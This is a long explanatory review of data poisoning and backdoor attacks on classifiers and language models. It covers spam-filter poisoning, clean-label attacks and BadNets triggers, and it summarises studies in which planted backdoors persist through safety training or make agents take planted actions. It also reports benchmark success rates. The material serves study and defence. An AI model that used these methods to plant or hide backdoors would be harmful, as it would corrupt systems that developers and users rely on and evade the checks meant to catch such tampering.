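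An applicant who games a score to get a loan can also affect the lender's next model, because the altered record can enter its training set. This isn't data poisoning in the strict sense, since the applicant isn't trying to change the model. Suppose someone with a true score of 560 reaches 600 and gets the loan. If the bank waits to see who repays, the next model may learn that a score of 600 is less reliable, which would hurt honest applicants with that score. If the bank instead uses the old model's decision as the label, the new model trains on a record that wrongly labels this applicant creditworthy. *Automating Data Annotation under Strategic Human Agents* (2024) analyses a loop of this second kind, in which a college retrains on its old data, some new cases labelled by people, and past applicants labelled by its latest model.

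A changed feature is often accurate, although the discussion so far treats it as false. An applicant who goes from 560 to 600 by paying off debts may have become more likely to repay. Hardt and colleagues' definition of success counts a loan to this person as a mistake because it depends only on the original features, and the applicant would be rejected under the 650 bar. In *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023), by contrast, changing a feature that causes the outcome also changes the outcome. In such a model, a pupil's results would improve from reading more but not from buying unread books.

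The bank should keep its cutoff at 600 if every point gained reflects a real improvement, and raise it to 650 if none does. To choose, it has to know which features cause repayment and which are only correlated with it, but a model can learn to predict repayment from past records without distinguishing the two.

### Shortcuts that nobody planted

A neural network can also rely on a feature that merely accompanies the object it is meant to recognize. If most photographs of cows show them on grass, a network can reduce its training error by using grass as evidence of a cow. Researchers call such a feature a shortcut. It works on test photographs from the same source but fails on a photograph of a cow on a beach.

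*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on detecting backdoors, calls weaknesses of this sort "natural trojans". It gives the example of a model that identifies buildings in aerial photographs. Schools often have a football pitch and military bases seldom do, so the model may learn that a pitch means a school. Someone who wanted to hide a base could build a pitch on it, and the pitch would work like a backdoor trigger even though nobody had tampered with the training data. Some of the report's contributors prefer the term "natural vulnerabilities", because "trojan" implies that somebody intended the weakness.

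It is hard to say how common such weaknesses are. In most rounds of the programme's tests, between 4 and 14 percent of the clean models looked suspicious, meaning that at least half of the competing teams' detectors failed to recognise them as clean. Nobody confirmed that these models had a weakness an attacker could use. In one round, half of the suspicious models had been trained on the same dataset, one of eleven. Reese and colleagues say that this dataset may have encouraged natural vulnerabilities, or that the detectors may have worked poorly on models trained on it.

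A more direct test used models that recognise traffic signs. The researchers searched for small patches that would make a clean model misread a sign, and restricted the search to patches resembling the triggers planted in other models. None of the patches they found had an attack success rate above 80 percent, compared with almost 100 percent for planted triggers. Random-noise patches of the same size almost always stayed below 10 percent. A natural weakness can therefore be serious, but in this test an attacker had to search for it, and it worked less reliably than a planted backdoor.

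Reese and colleagues also looked for shortcuts in a model trained on more than a million satellite images of about 60 kinds of site. For each kind, they checked whether the error rate depended on something that should not matter, such as the hour, the month or the cloud cover. For military facilities, the error rate between eight and nine in the morning differed from the rate at other times by about 14 standard errors, far more than chance would explain. However, they had picked the hour with the largest difference, and images taken at that hour may also come from different places. The model's accuracy therefore varies with the circumstances of the photograph, but the time of day may not be the cause.

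An outsider can also create a shortcut on purpose. The red herrings in the worm samples created one in Polygraph, and correctly labelled pictures that all share an irrelevant detail can create one in a neural network. The network cannot distinguish a planted pattern in its training data from an accidental one.

Reese and colleagues found very little research on natural trojans in language models, where a harmless phrase might trigger a biased or toxic answer. They expect natural trojans to be harder to remove than some planted backdoors, which further training can sometimes erase. A natural trojan comes from patterns in ordinary data, so the developer may have to change the data, for example by adding photographs of military bases that do have football pitches.

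## How can planted examples make a classifier fail?

An attacker who can add data to a training set still has to decide what to add. A classifier, which is a model that sorts inputs into classes such as "spam" and "legitimate", fits all its training data together. A hundred careless additions may therefore change nothing, while one well-chosen addition can do a lot of damage. Researchers treat the choice as an optimisation problem:

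choose P to maximise S(w), where w minimises the training error on C + P

C is the clean data, P is the set of planted examples, w is the parameters of the trained model, and S is the attacker's measure of success. In an availability attack, S is the model's error rate on ordinary inputs. In a targeted attack, S is high if the model gives the attacker's chosen answer on one particular input. The attacker faces limits on P, such as how many examples it can contain and how odd they may look.

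The attacker's problem has two levels because judging a set of planted examples requires working out which model the developer would get by training on it. That is easy for a spam filter that counts words, since anyone can recompute the ratios with the planted messages included. A deep neural network, which has many layers of parameters, reaches its final parameters through thousands of small steps, each starting where the previous one ended. Changing one planted picture alters every later step, and the attacker would have to trace the effect through all of training. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, call a direct solution intractable for such networks. The developer also starts from random parameters and shuffles the data, so the attacker can't know exactly which model will result.

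Attackers of deep networks therefore rely on approximations. *MetaPoison* (2020) describes one that looks only a few training steps ahead. Geiping and colleagues calculated that it still took as much computing as 8,893 passes through the training data. They estimated that it would need more than 500 days on one graphics processor to poison ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs. Their own approximation took less than four hours.

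This difficulty protects networks less than it seems to, because a failed attack may only mean that the approximation was poor. In 2017, Muñoz-González and colleagues found that methods that had worked against other learning algorithms failed on neural networks, and concluded that neural networks resist poisoning better. Three years later, *MetaPoison* reported the first successful clean-label attack on deep networks trained from scratch.

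### Making a spam filter useless

In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues described the earliest availability attack on a spam filter. Their target was SpamBayes, an open-source filter with more than 700,000 downloads. They assumed that the attacker could only send email and that the filter would always train on this email as spam. That label was correct, because the messages were junk. But the messages also contained tens of thousands of ordinary words, which SpamBayes learned to treat as signs of spam.

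The training set had 10,000 messages, half of them spam. When attack emails made up 1 percent of the set (101 messages), SpamBayes misclassified 36 percent of legitimate mail as spam or "unsure". At that point, users would have to search their junk folders for real messages, and most would be better off without the filter.

The attacker supplied 1 percent of the messages but most of the words in the training data, because the attack emails were very long. At 2 percent of the messages, they contained more than six times as many words as all the other mail combined, so at 1 percent they must have contained about three times as many. A filter that limited how much it learned from any one email would presumably have been harder to poison.

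Nelson and colleagues also tested a targeted version, in which a company tries to keep a competitor's bid from reaching a customer. The attacker guesses some of the words in the bid and sends the customer junk mail containing them. With 300 such emails added to a mailbox of 5,000, guessing 30 percent of the bid's words changed the filter's decision on 60 percent of the target messages. The test used only 20 target messages, so the figure is rough.

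Their main defence was to measure the harm each message does before adding it to the training data. The defender trains a small filter with and without the message and compares the two on other mail whose labels are known. If the message makes the filter noticeably worse, the defender discards it. In a small trial, this caught every email from the untargeted attack and wrongly rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. Each attack email reduced the number of legitimate messages the filter classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while no ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4.

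The same defence failed against the targeted attack, because a message designed to block one future email does not visibly worsen how the filter classifies mail the defender already has. The trial also used training sets of only 20 messages, in which a single email has a lot of influence. The effect of one message would be much harder to detect in a set of 10,000, and retraining a deep network once for every training example would take far too much computation.

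### False labels

A support vector machine is a classifier that separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. Only the training examples near the boundary, or on the wrong side of it, determine its position. The developer could delete all the others and get the same model. This makes the method efficient, but it also means one example in the right place can move the boundary.

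Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, measured how much a planted example can raise a classifier's error rate. They trained support vector machines on 100 examples to distinguish pairs of handwritten digits, such as 7 and 1. In the runs they show, a single planted image raised the error rate from 2–5 percent to 15–20 percent. Mislabeling one randomly chosen image did much less damage. To design the planted image, they had to account for how it would change the trained classifier. They could do this fairly directly because the best boundary shifts smoothly as the planted example changes. However, they assumed that the attacker knows the training data, which they describe as generally unrealistic, and one image in 100 is a larger share than most outsiders could expect to plant.

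Some attackers, such as dishonest crowd workers or users who file false reports, control the labels but not the examples. They can change correct labels to wrong ones, which is called label flipping. This leaves no strange-looking pictures or files, as *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) points out, but anyone who checks the labels can see they are wrong.

The attacker must choose which labels to flip. With 100 training examples and 10 flips, there are about 17 trillion combinations. In *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (2022, first published in a journal in 2015), Xiao, Biggio and colleagues show that finding the most damaging combination is NP-hard. They used shortcuts to search for damaging combinations, and the ones they found raised the error rate of support vector machines on both artificial and real data. They too assumed an attacker who knows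 the whole system and its training data.

Deep networks can learn well even when most of their training labels are random. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, trained networks on handwritten digits with 100 randomly labelled images for every correctly labelled one. The best network still recognised 91 percent of test digits. With ten random labels for every correct one, a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, was right about 85 percent of the time.

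Suppose the training set contains one correctly labelled picture of a 7 and 100 copies of it with random labels. About ten of the copies will be labelled 7 by chance, and about ten will be labelled with each of the other nine digits. The correct label then appears about 11 times and each wrong label about 10 times. The wrong labels pull the network in nine different directions and largely cancel out, so a small surplus of correct labels is enough for it to learn the right answer if the training set is large. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves a version of this for some networks. With K classes, these networks can still approach the best possible accuracy as the data grows if every wrong label is equally likely and the probability of a wrong label is below (K − 1)/K, which is 90 percent for ten classes.

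An attacker has no reason to spread the errors evenly. When Rolnick and colleagues concentrated the false labels on particular wrong classes, accuracy stayed high until the most common wrong label was almost as frequent as the correct one. An attacker would therefore need a great many false labels to ruin a whole class by crude relabelling, though Rolnick and colleagues assume random errors and make no claim about deliberate attacks. But a classifier with high average accuracy can still fail on a particular input. An attacker who controls labels can plant one picture with a false label, and a network flexible enough to memorise that picture will probably give the false answer when it is given the picture again.

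Fewer researchers have tried to lower a deep network's overall accuracy with planted data. One attempt, *Let the Neurons Die* (2026), reports that adding 200 examples to a training set of handwritten digits could leave accuracy ten percentage points lower after five passes through the data. That is a large effect for so few examples, but five passes is a short training run. In some versions of the attack, the network was almost as accurate as one trained on clean data by the end.

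### Correct labels that change one answer

In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) studied an attacker who wants the model to misclassify one particular image but can plant only examples whose labels look right.

The attack exploits the difference between how a picture looks to a person and which features a network computes from it. A photograph can look like a dog and be correctly labeled "dog" while the network computes features for it that are very close to those of a particular fish picture. To fit the label, training moves the decision boundary, the dividing line between the two classes, until the planted photograph falls on the dog side. Because the fish picture has similar features, it often ends up on the dog side too. The attacker doesn't have to alter the fish picture, and a person checking the training set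 sees only a correctly labeled dog.

Shafahi and colleagues first tested this on a pretrained network. They kept its learned features fixed and retrained only the last layer to distinguish dogs from fish, a common way to build a classifier from little data. They ran 1,099 trials, each with a different target picture and one planted image among about 1,800 training photographs. The attack succeeded every time, and overall accuracy fell by an average of only 0.2 percentage points, from 99.5 percent.

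The perfect score was partly due to the set-up, as the researchers acknowledge. The last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and only 1,801 training examples, so it could fit every example exactly, including the planted one. The attacker also knew the network's parameters, though not the rest of the training data. An attacker could realistically have this knowledge when a developer builds on a public model, which anyone can download.

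When Shafahi and colleagues let all the layers train, a single planted picture no longer worked. The network adjusted its earlier layers until the planted picture's features looked like those of its own class again, which left the target where it was, and the decision boundary hardly moved. With about 50 planted pictures, the attack succeeded up to 60 percent of the time on CIFAR-10, though the network still started from already trained parameters.

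Geiping and colleagues attacked networks that started from random parameters, which is harder because the features aren't fixed in advance. They reported an 80 percent success rate on ImageNet after changing 0.05 percent of the images, or roughly 600 pictures. Each experiment used only ten random targets, so the true rate could be quite different. They also uploaded a poisoned version of ImageNet to Google's Cloud AutoML, a service that trains a model without revealing how. The resulting model ranked the attacker's label first for the target in one of five runs and among the top five labels in every run.

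### What happened under uniform tests

By 2020, a survey of 28 organisations had found that data poisoning was the attack on machine learning they feared most. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) asked how much of that fear the published attacks justified. Every research group had tested its method in its own way, often on unusual networks and with few trials. For example, the original Poison Frogs experiments on CIFAR-10 mostly tested whether a network could be made to mistake aeroplanes for frogs, and success rates changed dramatically when the classes were chosen at random.

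Schwarzschild and colleagues first repeated four attacks under conditions close to the original ones and got high success rates. They then changed one condition at a time. When they used the most common training algorithm and added randomly flipped and cropped copies of the pictures, as most developers do, the success rate fell from 92 to 51 percent for the Poison Frogs method and from 88 to 19 percent for the convex polytope method. Some of the supposedly clean pictures were also visibly damaged, including one of an unrecognisable cat.

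Their benchmark gave every method the same random targets, limited how much it could alter a picture, and let it poison 1 percent of the training data. These are the success rates on CIFAR-10, in percent:

| Attack | Close to original conditions | Last layer retrained, attacker knows the network | Last layer retrained, attacker doesn't know the network | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
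| Poison Frogs | 92 | 22 | 7 | 1.3 |
| Convex polytope | 88 | 33 | 7 | 0.7 |
| Bullseye polytope | not repeated | 85 | 8.5 | 2.3 |
| Witches' Brew | not repeated | not tested | not tested | 26 |
| Clean-label backdoor | 86 | 5 | 6.5 | 1.0 |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69 | 10 | 9.5 | 2.7 |

Bullseye polytope, the strongest attack on retrained last layers, also depended most on knowledge of the network. It succeeded 85 percent of the time against a network the attacker knew and 8.5 percent of the time against other networks. An outsider who poisons a web page rarely knows which network a developer will train, so the lower figure is usually more relevant, except when the developer builds on a public model.

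The attacks also depended on the exact target picture. When the researchers mirrored the target left to right, the Poison Frogs method worked only 7 percent of the time. This kind of attack would probably fail to make a camera overlook a certain car, because the attacker can't control the angle or the light. The limitation wouldn't protect a filter, since an attacker can submit the exact file they want it to accept.

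An attack's success at a given poisoning rate is hard to generalize from one dataset to another. When Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the rate at 1 percent but changed the size of the training set, success rates changed with no consistent pattern.

The low benchmark scores reflect how fragile the methods of the time were, so they don't show that networks are safe. Witches' Brew was the newest method in the table and did about ten times better than any other against CIFAR-10 networks trained from scratch. Geiping and colleagues ran the same benchmark and got an average score of 30 percent across three types of network, but only 8 percent on one of them, VGG11. When they designed the planted pictures to work on all three types, the average rose to 41 percent and the VGG11 score to 35 percent. An attacker who doesn't know which type of network will be trained can therefore partly compensate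 by using more computing.

### Easy and hard targets

Later work suggests that any single success rate obscures wide variation between attacks. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, used the Witches' Brew method on 100 CIFAR-10 pictures of aeroplanes. They tried to induce each of the nine wrong answers for every picture, making 900 attacks, and ran each attack on eight newly trained networks. The average success rate was 79 percent, but 59 percent of the attacks worked on all eight networks and 17 percent worked less than 40 percent of the time. The average is much higher than in the 2021 benchmark, probably partly because the attacker in this study knew the type of network.

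A picture's difficulty turned out to depend on how steadily a clean network recognises it. Xu and colleagues trained a clean network 100 times from different random starting points and checked its answer for each picture after each of 40 passes through the data. They scored each picture by the share of correct answers:

score = correct answers ÷ (100 runs × 40 passes)

Lower-scoring pictures were easier to attack. Attacks succeeded 22 percent of the time on one photograph of a car that scored 0.999, and 90 percent of the time on another that scored 0.68. Among aeroplanes, the success rate was 47 percent for the 50 highest-scoring pictures and 94 percent for the 50 lowest-scoring ones. The network's confidence at the end of training could not replace this score. In one test, a group of pictures that the network classified with more than 99.9 percent confidence was still easy to attack.

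Some of the easy targets were pictures that the network got wrong even without poisoning. In 1,135 of the 9,000 combinations of a picture and a wrong answer, the clean network already gave that wrong answer, so the researchers excluded these when they compared different wrong answers. The gap between stable and unstable pictures also depends on how much data the attacker controls. For pictures of dogs, almost every attack succeeded when 1 percent of the training data was poisoned. At 0.1 percent, or about 50 images, attacks succeeded 26 percent of the time on the most stable pictures and 66 percent of the time on the least stable.

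Xu and colleagues conclude that researchers should report success on the hardest targets, because averages over random pictures make attacks look stronger than they are. That is a fair test for an attacker who needs one specific picture misread. But an attacker who would accept any of a thousand pictures can choose an easy one, so the average understates the danger from that attacker.

Developers cannot yet rely on the score to find the pictures that need protection. Among 200 randomly chosen aeroplanes, it correlated only weakly (−0.14) with the success of the Witches' Brew method. On TinyImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes and only 500 training pictures in each, the pattern partly reversed. Attacks aiming for one particular wrong answer succeeded 66 percent of the time on the highest-scoring pictures and 25 percent on the lowest-scoring ones. Xu and colleagues attribute this to too little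 training data per class, which made the network's answers erratic from one pass to the next.

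## What is a backdoor, and why do ordinary tests miss it?

The targeted attacks in the previous section change a model's answer on one input that the attacker picks before training. A backdoor is more flexible, because the attacker can activate it later by adding the trigger to almost any input. It is also harder to notice, since a backdoored model can pass any test that doesn't contain the trigger.

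### How a model learns a trigger

Suppose an attacker adds 50 spam messages to a spam filter's training set of 10,000 messages. The 50 all carry the same unusual mark and are labelled "legitimate". A model that ignores the mark will get most of them wrong, because they read like spam, while a model that treats the mark as proof of legitimate mail will get them all right. None of the original 10,000 messages contains the mark, so relying on it causes no errors elsewhere, and training therefore favours this rule.

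The mark has to be rare for this to work. In the earlier "refund" example, the attacker changed the evidence for a word that also appears in real mail, so the filter started to misclassify real mail. If a mark appears nowhere else, the filter can give it any weight without changing how it classifies other messages.

The model also has to be flexible enough for the mark to override the rest of the message. A filter that counts words would treat the mark as strong evidence but still multiply it by the ratios for all the other words, so it might block a marked message full of typical spam. A neural network can learn the mark as an exception that outweighs the other words. *Backdoor Learning Curves* (2021) identifies three things that determine whether a backdoor works: the complexity of the model, the share of planted examples, and the size of the trigger.

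### Why the test score stays the same

Developers normally test a model on examples they held back from training. Suppose an unpoisoned spam filter classifies 98 percent of 10,000 test messages correctly. If the mark occurs by chance in one message in a million, there is a 99 percent probability that the test set contains no marked messages. A backdoored filter that treats unmarked mail the same way will then also score 98 percent, even if it lets through every spam message that carries the mark. A larger test set hardly helps, because even a million messages would contain only about one with the mark.

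The test can also be misleading if the developer splits the collected mail at random into training and test sets. Some of the planted messages then end up in the test set, falsely labelled "legitimate". When the filter lets them through, its output matches their labels, so the planted behaviour counts as correct.

Adding the mark to the test messages would expose the backdoor immediately, but the developer doesn't know what the mark is.

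### Traffic signs and faces

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, gave the best-known demonstration. They trained a network on 8,612 pictures to recognise three kinds of US traffic sign. To plant the backdoor, they added copies of training pictures with a sticker about the size of a Post-it note on the sign, and labelled the stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. They tried three sticker designs, with these results in percent:

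| | Honest network | Design 1 | Design 2 | Design 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy on clean signs | 90.0 | 89.3 | 87.1 | 90.2 |
| Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs | 88.3 | 82.9 | 76.3 | 84.7 |
| Stickered stop signs read as speed limits | – | 90.3 | 94.2 | 93.7 |

Gu and colleagues concluded that all three networks would pass a validation test, because their average accuracy was close to that of the honestly trained network. But their accuracy on speed-limit signs was 4 to 12 percentage points lower, so a developer who checked each class separately might have become suspicious. The developer would need an honestly trained network for comparison, and a customer who has paid someone else for the training usually doesn't have one. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, propose using several measures of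 clean performance, since no single accuracy figure covers everything a language model does.

The researchers also put a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95 percent confidence. This is only one photograph, but it shows that the sticker doesn't have to be added digitally.

Three groups of neurons in the network became active only when the sticker was present. The researchers kept the layers containing these neurons and retrained the later ones on clean pictures of Swedish signs. The sticker still reduced accuracy from 74.9 to 61.6 percent. In a network without the backdoor, retrained in the same way, accuracy fell only from 72.7 to 70.2 percent.

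The attacker in *BadNets* is a company hired to train the network, or someone who publishes a finished model, rather than an outsider. In a separate experiment with handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues sometimes had to adjust the training settings to make the attack work, which an outsider could not do.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, studied a much weaker attacker, who knows neither the model nor the training data and can only add a few pictures. They attacked a face recognition system trained on about 600,000 pictures of 1,283 people. In the simplest version, the attacker wants the system to identify one particular photograph of a face as a different person. With five planted pictures, this attack worked in all ten repetitions.

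A trigger that works on any face required more planted pictures. With 57 of them, each showing the trigger on someone's face and labelled with the target person's name, the attack succeeded about 90 percent of the time. The poisoned models' accuracy on clean pictures stayed between 97.5 and 98 percent, compared with 97.83 percent for an unpoisoned model. When the researchers made the triggers faint in the planted pictures, results varied widely by trigger: 57 pictures gave a success rate above 90 percent with one trigger but only 7 percent with another that covered less of the face.

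The poisoning rate here is about 0.01 percent, which makes the attack look more efficient than it is. The system had an average of about 470 pictures per person, so 57 planted pictures would make up roughly a tenth of the target person's training pictures.

Chen and colleagues also tested the attack with a real object in front of a camera, using five volunteers. For two of them, 40 planted pictures were enough for every test photograph to fool the system. For the other three, some photographs still failed with 200. The bigger obstacle for an outsider is the labels, because the attack needs pictures of one person filed under another's name. Chen and colleagues suggest that an insider on the data collection team could plant the mislabeled pictures.

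### Backdoors with correct labels

In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) asked whether a backdoor needs false labels. They first tried adding the trigger to correctly labelled pictures of the target class in CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes, but this mostly failed. Even with the trigger on 1,250 of the target class's 5,000 training pictures, the attack success rate exceeded 50 percent for only one of the ten classes.

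The failure makes sense because a network can recognise a clear picture of a bird from the bird itself. The trigger doesn't reduce the error any further, so training does little to make the network rely on it.

Turner and colleagues therefore altered the pictures slightly, so that a network would find them hard to classify but a person would still see a bird. This made the trigger the easiest way for the network to get the right answer. With only 75 altered pictures, or 0.15 percent of the training set, the attack's success rate exceeded 50 percent for half the classes. To confirm the explanation, the researchers measured the network's error on the planted pictures during training, with and without the trigger. The error was low with the trigger and stayed high without it, so the network was relying heavily on the trigger.

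Accuracy on clean pictures didn't visibly change except in one extreme case. When every training picture of a class carried the trigger, the network relied on the trigger completely and misclassified that class whenever it was missing. An ordinary test would reveal this immediately, so a backdoor stays hidden only if the model also learns the real features from clean examples.

These attacks were less reliable than the early results suggest. Training on randomly flipped and cropped copies made the basic version nearly useless, but a modified trigger worked even better with such copies. The "clean-label backdoor" that did so poorly in Schwarzschild and colleagues' benchmark was a version of this attack.

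### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that an attacker who trains a model can plant some backdoors that are undetectable. In its example, a bank hires a company to build a loan classifier. The company delivers an accurate model and keeps a secret key that lets it alter any application slightly so that the model approves it. People sometimes cite this result as proof that nobody can detect data poisoning, but it does not cover attackers who can only tamper with the training data.

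They call a backdoor undetectable if, for every efficient test,

|P(test flags a backdoored model) − P(test flags an honest model)| is negligible

"Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. "Negligible" means that the difference shrinks faster than one over any such power, so a test with a negligible difference is barely better than guessing.

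One of their constructions works for any classifier, but it hides the backdoor only from people who can only submit inputs and see the answers. It uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The company builds a signature check into the model, and a valid signature in the input changes the model's answer. Finding an input that activates the backdoor is as hard as forging a signature. But someone who inspects the model's parameters may well notice the check.

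Another type of backdoor goes undetected even when someone inspects all the parameters and training data. The company runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the algorithm's random numbers. The proof assumes that certain cryptographic problems are hard to solve, and it covers only simple networks with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights are random and never trained. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether such a backdoor could survive the step-by-step training used for practical networks.

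An outsider cannot build a signature check into a model or choose its random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues thought data poisoning would probably not produce an undetectable backdoor, because existing methods could already find statistical traces of poisoning.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved a related limit for attackers who work through false labels. If a model can learn from a set of labelled examples which inputs contain the trigger, a defender with as many such examples can repeat the training and learn the same rule. For example, if the attacker's model misses at most 5 percent of triggered inputs and reacts to at most 5 percent of others, the defender's copy of the rule will be wrong at most 5 percent of the time. The attacker therefore cannot plant a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

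Kaneko tested this on four language models with two secret rules about sequences of 16 numbers. When the rule depended on one position in the sequence, the attacker's models applied it to new sequences with 86 to 94 percent accuracy, and the defender's models reconstructed it with 85 to 93 percent accuracy. When the rule depended on all 16 positions, both sides were about 50 percent accurate, the same as guessing. The attacker's models had partly memorised their training examples but had learned no rule that worked on new ones.

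The theorem offers limited reassurance in practice because the defender needs many examples of inputs that activate the backdoor, and a defender who has never seen the model misbehave has none. The theorem is also about identifying the trigger, not detecting that a backdoor exists. It doesn't cover attacks like Turner and colleagues', in which the attacker alters the pictures but keeps all the labels correct.

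### Whether safety training removes a backdoor

Later training may not erase a backdoor that developers fail to find. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in language models and found that they could persist through standard safety training, according to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025). The researchers acted as the developer to test whether a backdoor would last once planted, so the result doesn't show whether an outsider could create an equally durable one by scattering text across the web.

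Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a case closer to an outsider's situation. They poisoned only the pretraining data, then used three stages of post-training on clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. In their largest model, with 4 billion parameters, the attack success rate was 92.0 percent after the first stage and 92.7 percent after the last. They counted an attack as successful if the agent took the planted action in at least one of 32 attempts, so the rate for a single attempt is lower.

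Ordinary tests again did not reveal the poisoning. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 percent on standard benchmarks, and an unpoisoned one averaged 58.3 percent.

Fine-tuning a model on clean data may still weaken some backdoors. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) notes that researchers have explored this as a lightweight remedy, but that some poisoning survives it. The paper suggests that survival depends partly on how the attacker trained the backdoor.

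### Triggers made of ordinary content

Early attacks on language models used odd words or characters as triggers because real text rarely contains them. Fendley and colleagues distinguish these fixed strings from triggers that depend on a concept or on the form of the whole text, which can't be found by searching for a particular word. A trigger can also be normal text that is common in the attacker's target environment.

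Hu and colleagues measured the 92.7 percent with an ordinary trigger of this kind. With a rare string, the same model reached only 10.5 percent. The comparison isn't exact, because the ordinary trigger was a natural part of the user's request, while the researchers inserted the rare string into extra material attached to the task. But that difference also makes ordinary triggers dangerous, because the victim supplies them without knowing, whereas an attacker has to get a rare string in front of the model after release, for example on a web page that the agent reads.

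A trigger made of ordinary content is more likely to be discovered, because it can turn up in the developer's tests. Suppose the trigger occurs naturally in one of every 1,000 test messages. A test set of 10,000 then contains about ten, and if the filter gets all ten wrong, its accuracy falls from 98 to about 97.9 percent. Chance alone causes differences of that size between test sets. If the trigger occurs in one message in 100, accuracy falls to about 97 percent, which a careful developer would notice. The best trigger for an attacker is therefore one that appears often where the target works but rarely in the developer's test data.

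Ordinary triggers also make the training data harder to clean, because deleting every document that contains a normal phrase may remove a lot of useful text. A developer loses almost nothing by deleting those that contain a meaningless string. Reese and colleagues warn that triggers based on abstract concepts or the context of a conversation defeat traditional detection methods for large language models.

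*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) showed that, without assumptions about what clean data looks like, a backdoor cannot be distinguished from a natural feature using the data alone. Suppose 50 correctly labelled photographs of speed-limit signs all show the same sticker. An attacker may have planted the photographs, or one town's road department may put that sticker on its signs. The photographs would look the same either way, so the developer needs other information, such as who took them and where.

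## How much poisoned text does it take to change a large language model?

Larger language models are pretrained on more text. According to Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, researchers therefore commonly assumed that an attacker would need proportionally more poisoned text to change them.

Dilution does work against some attacks. In the earlier spam filter example, the 180 planted "refund" messages cut the ratio from ten to about 1.2 because the provider had only 1,000 legitimate messages. With 100,000 messages of each kind, they would cut it only to about 9.2. Each additional clean message that contains "refund" gives the filter more evidence of how people normally use the word. But a backdoor's trigger appears in almost no clean text, so even a million more clean messages would give the filter almost no evidence about it.

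### Poisoning a fixed share of the data

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, tested whether poison planted only in the pretraining data still affects the finished chatbot. They trained models of five sizes, from about 600 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens of text, of which 0.1 percent was poisoned. They then turned the models into chatbots with clean fine-tuning and preference training. Separate models received each of four planted behaviours:

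| Planted behaviour | Needs a trigger? | Result after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Produce gibberish | Yes | Survived, on up to 100% of prompts |
| Repeat the private text in its prompt | Yes | Survived, more strongly in larger models |
| Prefer one product, or state a false fact | No | Survived as a consistent bias |
| Comply with harmful requests | Yes | No consistent rise in unsafe answers |

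"Survived" here means only that the poisoned models differed measurably from clean ones. Even after post-training, the models poisoned to comply with harmful requests often produced incoherent text when the trigger was present. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these models may have been too weak to learn a coherent harmful answer, in which case a more capable model might not fail in the same way.

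The researchers then reduced the amount of poison for the gibberish attack, their strongest. The attack worked about as well at 0.01 percent as at 0.1 percent, and still clearly survived post-training at 0.001 percent. But every model read the same 100 billion tokens, so 0.001 percent always meant a million planted tokens, and the experiment can't show whether the share of poisoned tokens or their number mattered.

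Zhang and colleagues considered it practical for an attacker to poison 0.1 percent of the training data. Wikipedia made up 4.3 percent of their source dataset, and Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could change 6.5 percent of Wikipedia, which would be almost 0.3 percent of the dataset. But in a dataset of a trillion tokens, 0.1 percent is a billion tokens of planted text.

A study of medical misinformation also measured the poisoned text as a share of the training data. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (AHRQ PSNet, 2025), a US government health agency's summary of the study's *Nature Medicine* article, reports that Alber, Yang and colleagues implanted false medical information in a popular training dataset. Corrupting 0.001 percent of the training data significantly increased the risk of medically harmful output, according to NYU Langone,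 the hospital system where the research team is based. Standard medical benchmarks didn't detect the poisoned models.

### Keeping the number fixed

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted the same number of poisoned documents in training sets of very different sizes. This let them separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from that of their share of the training data. The team came from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities.

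The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, each on 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They tested each of these eight combinations of model and dataset with 100, 250 and 500 planted documents, training three times on each number with different random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

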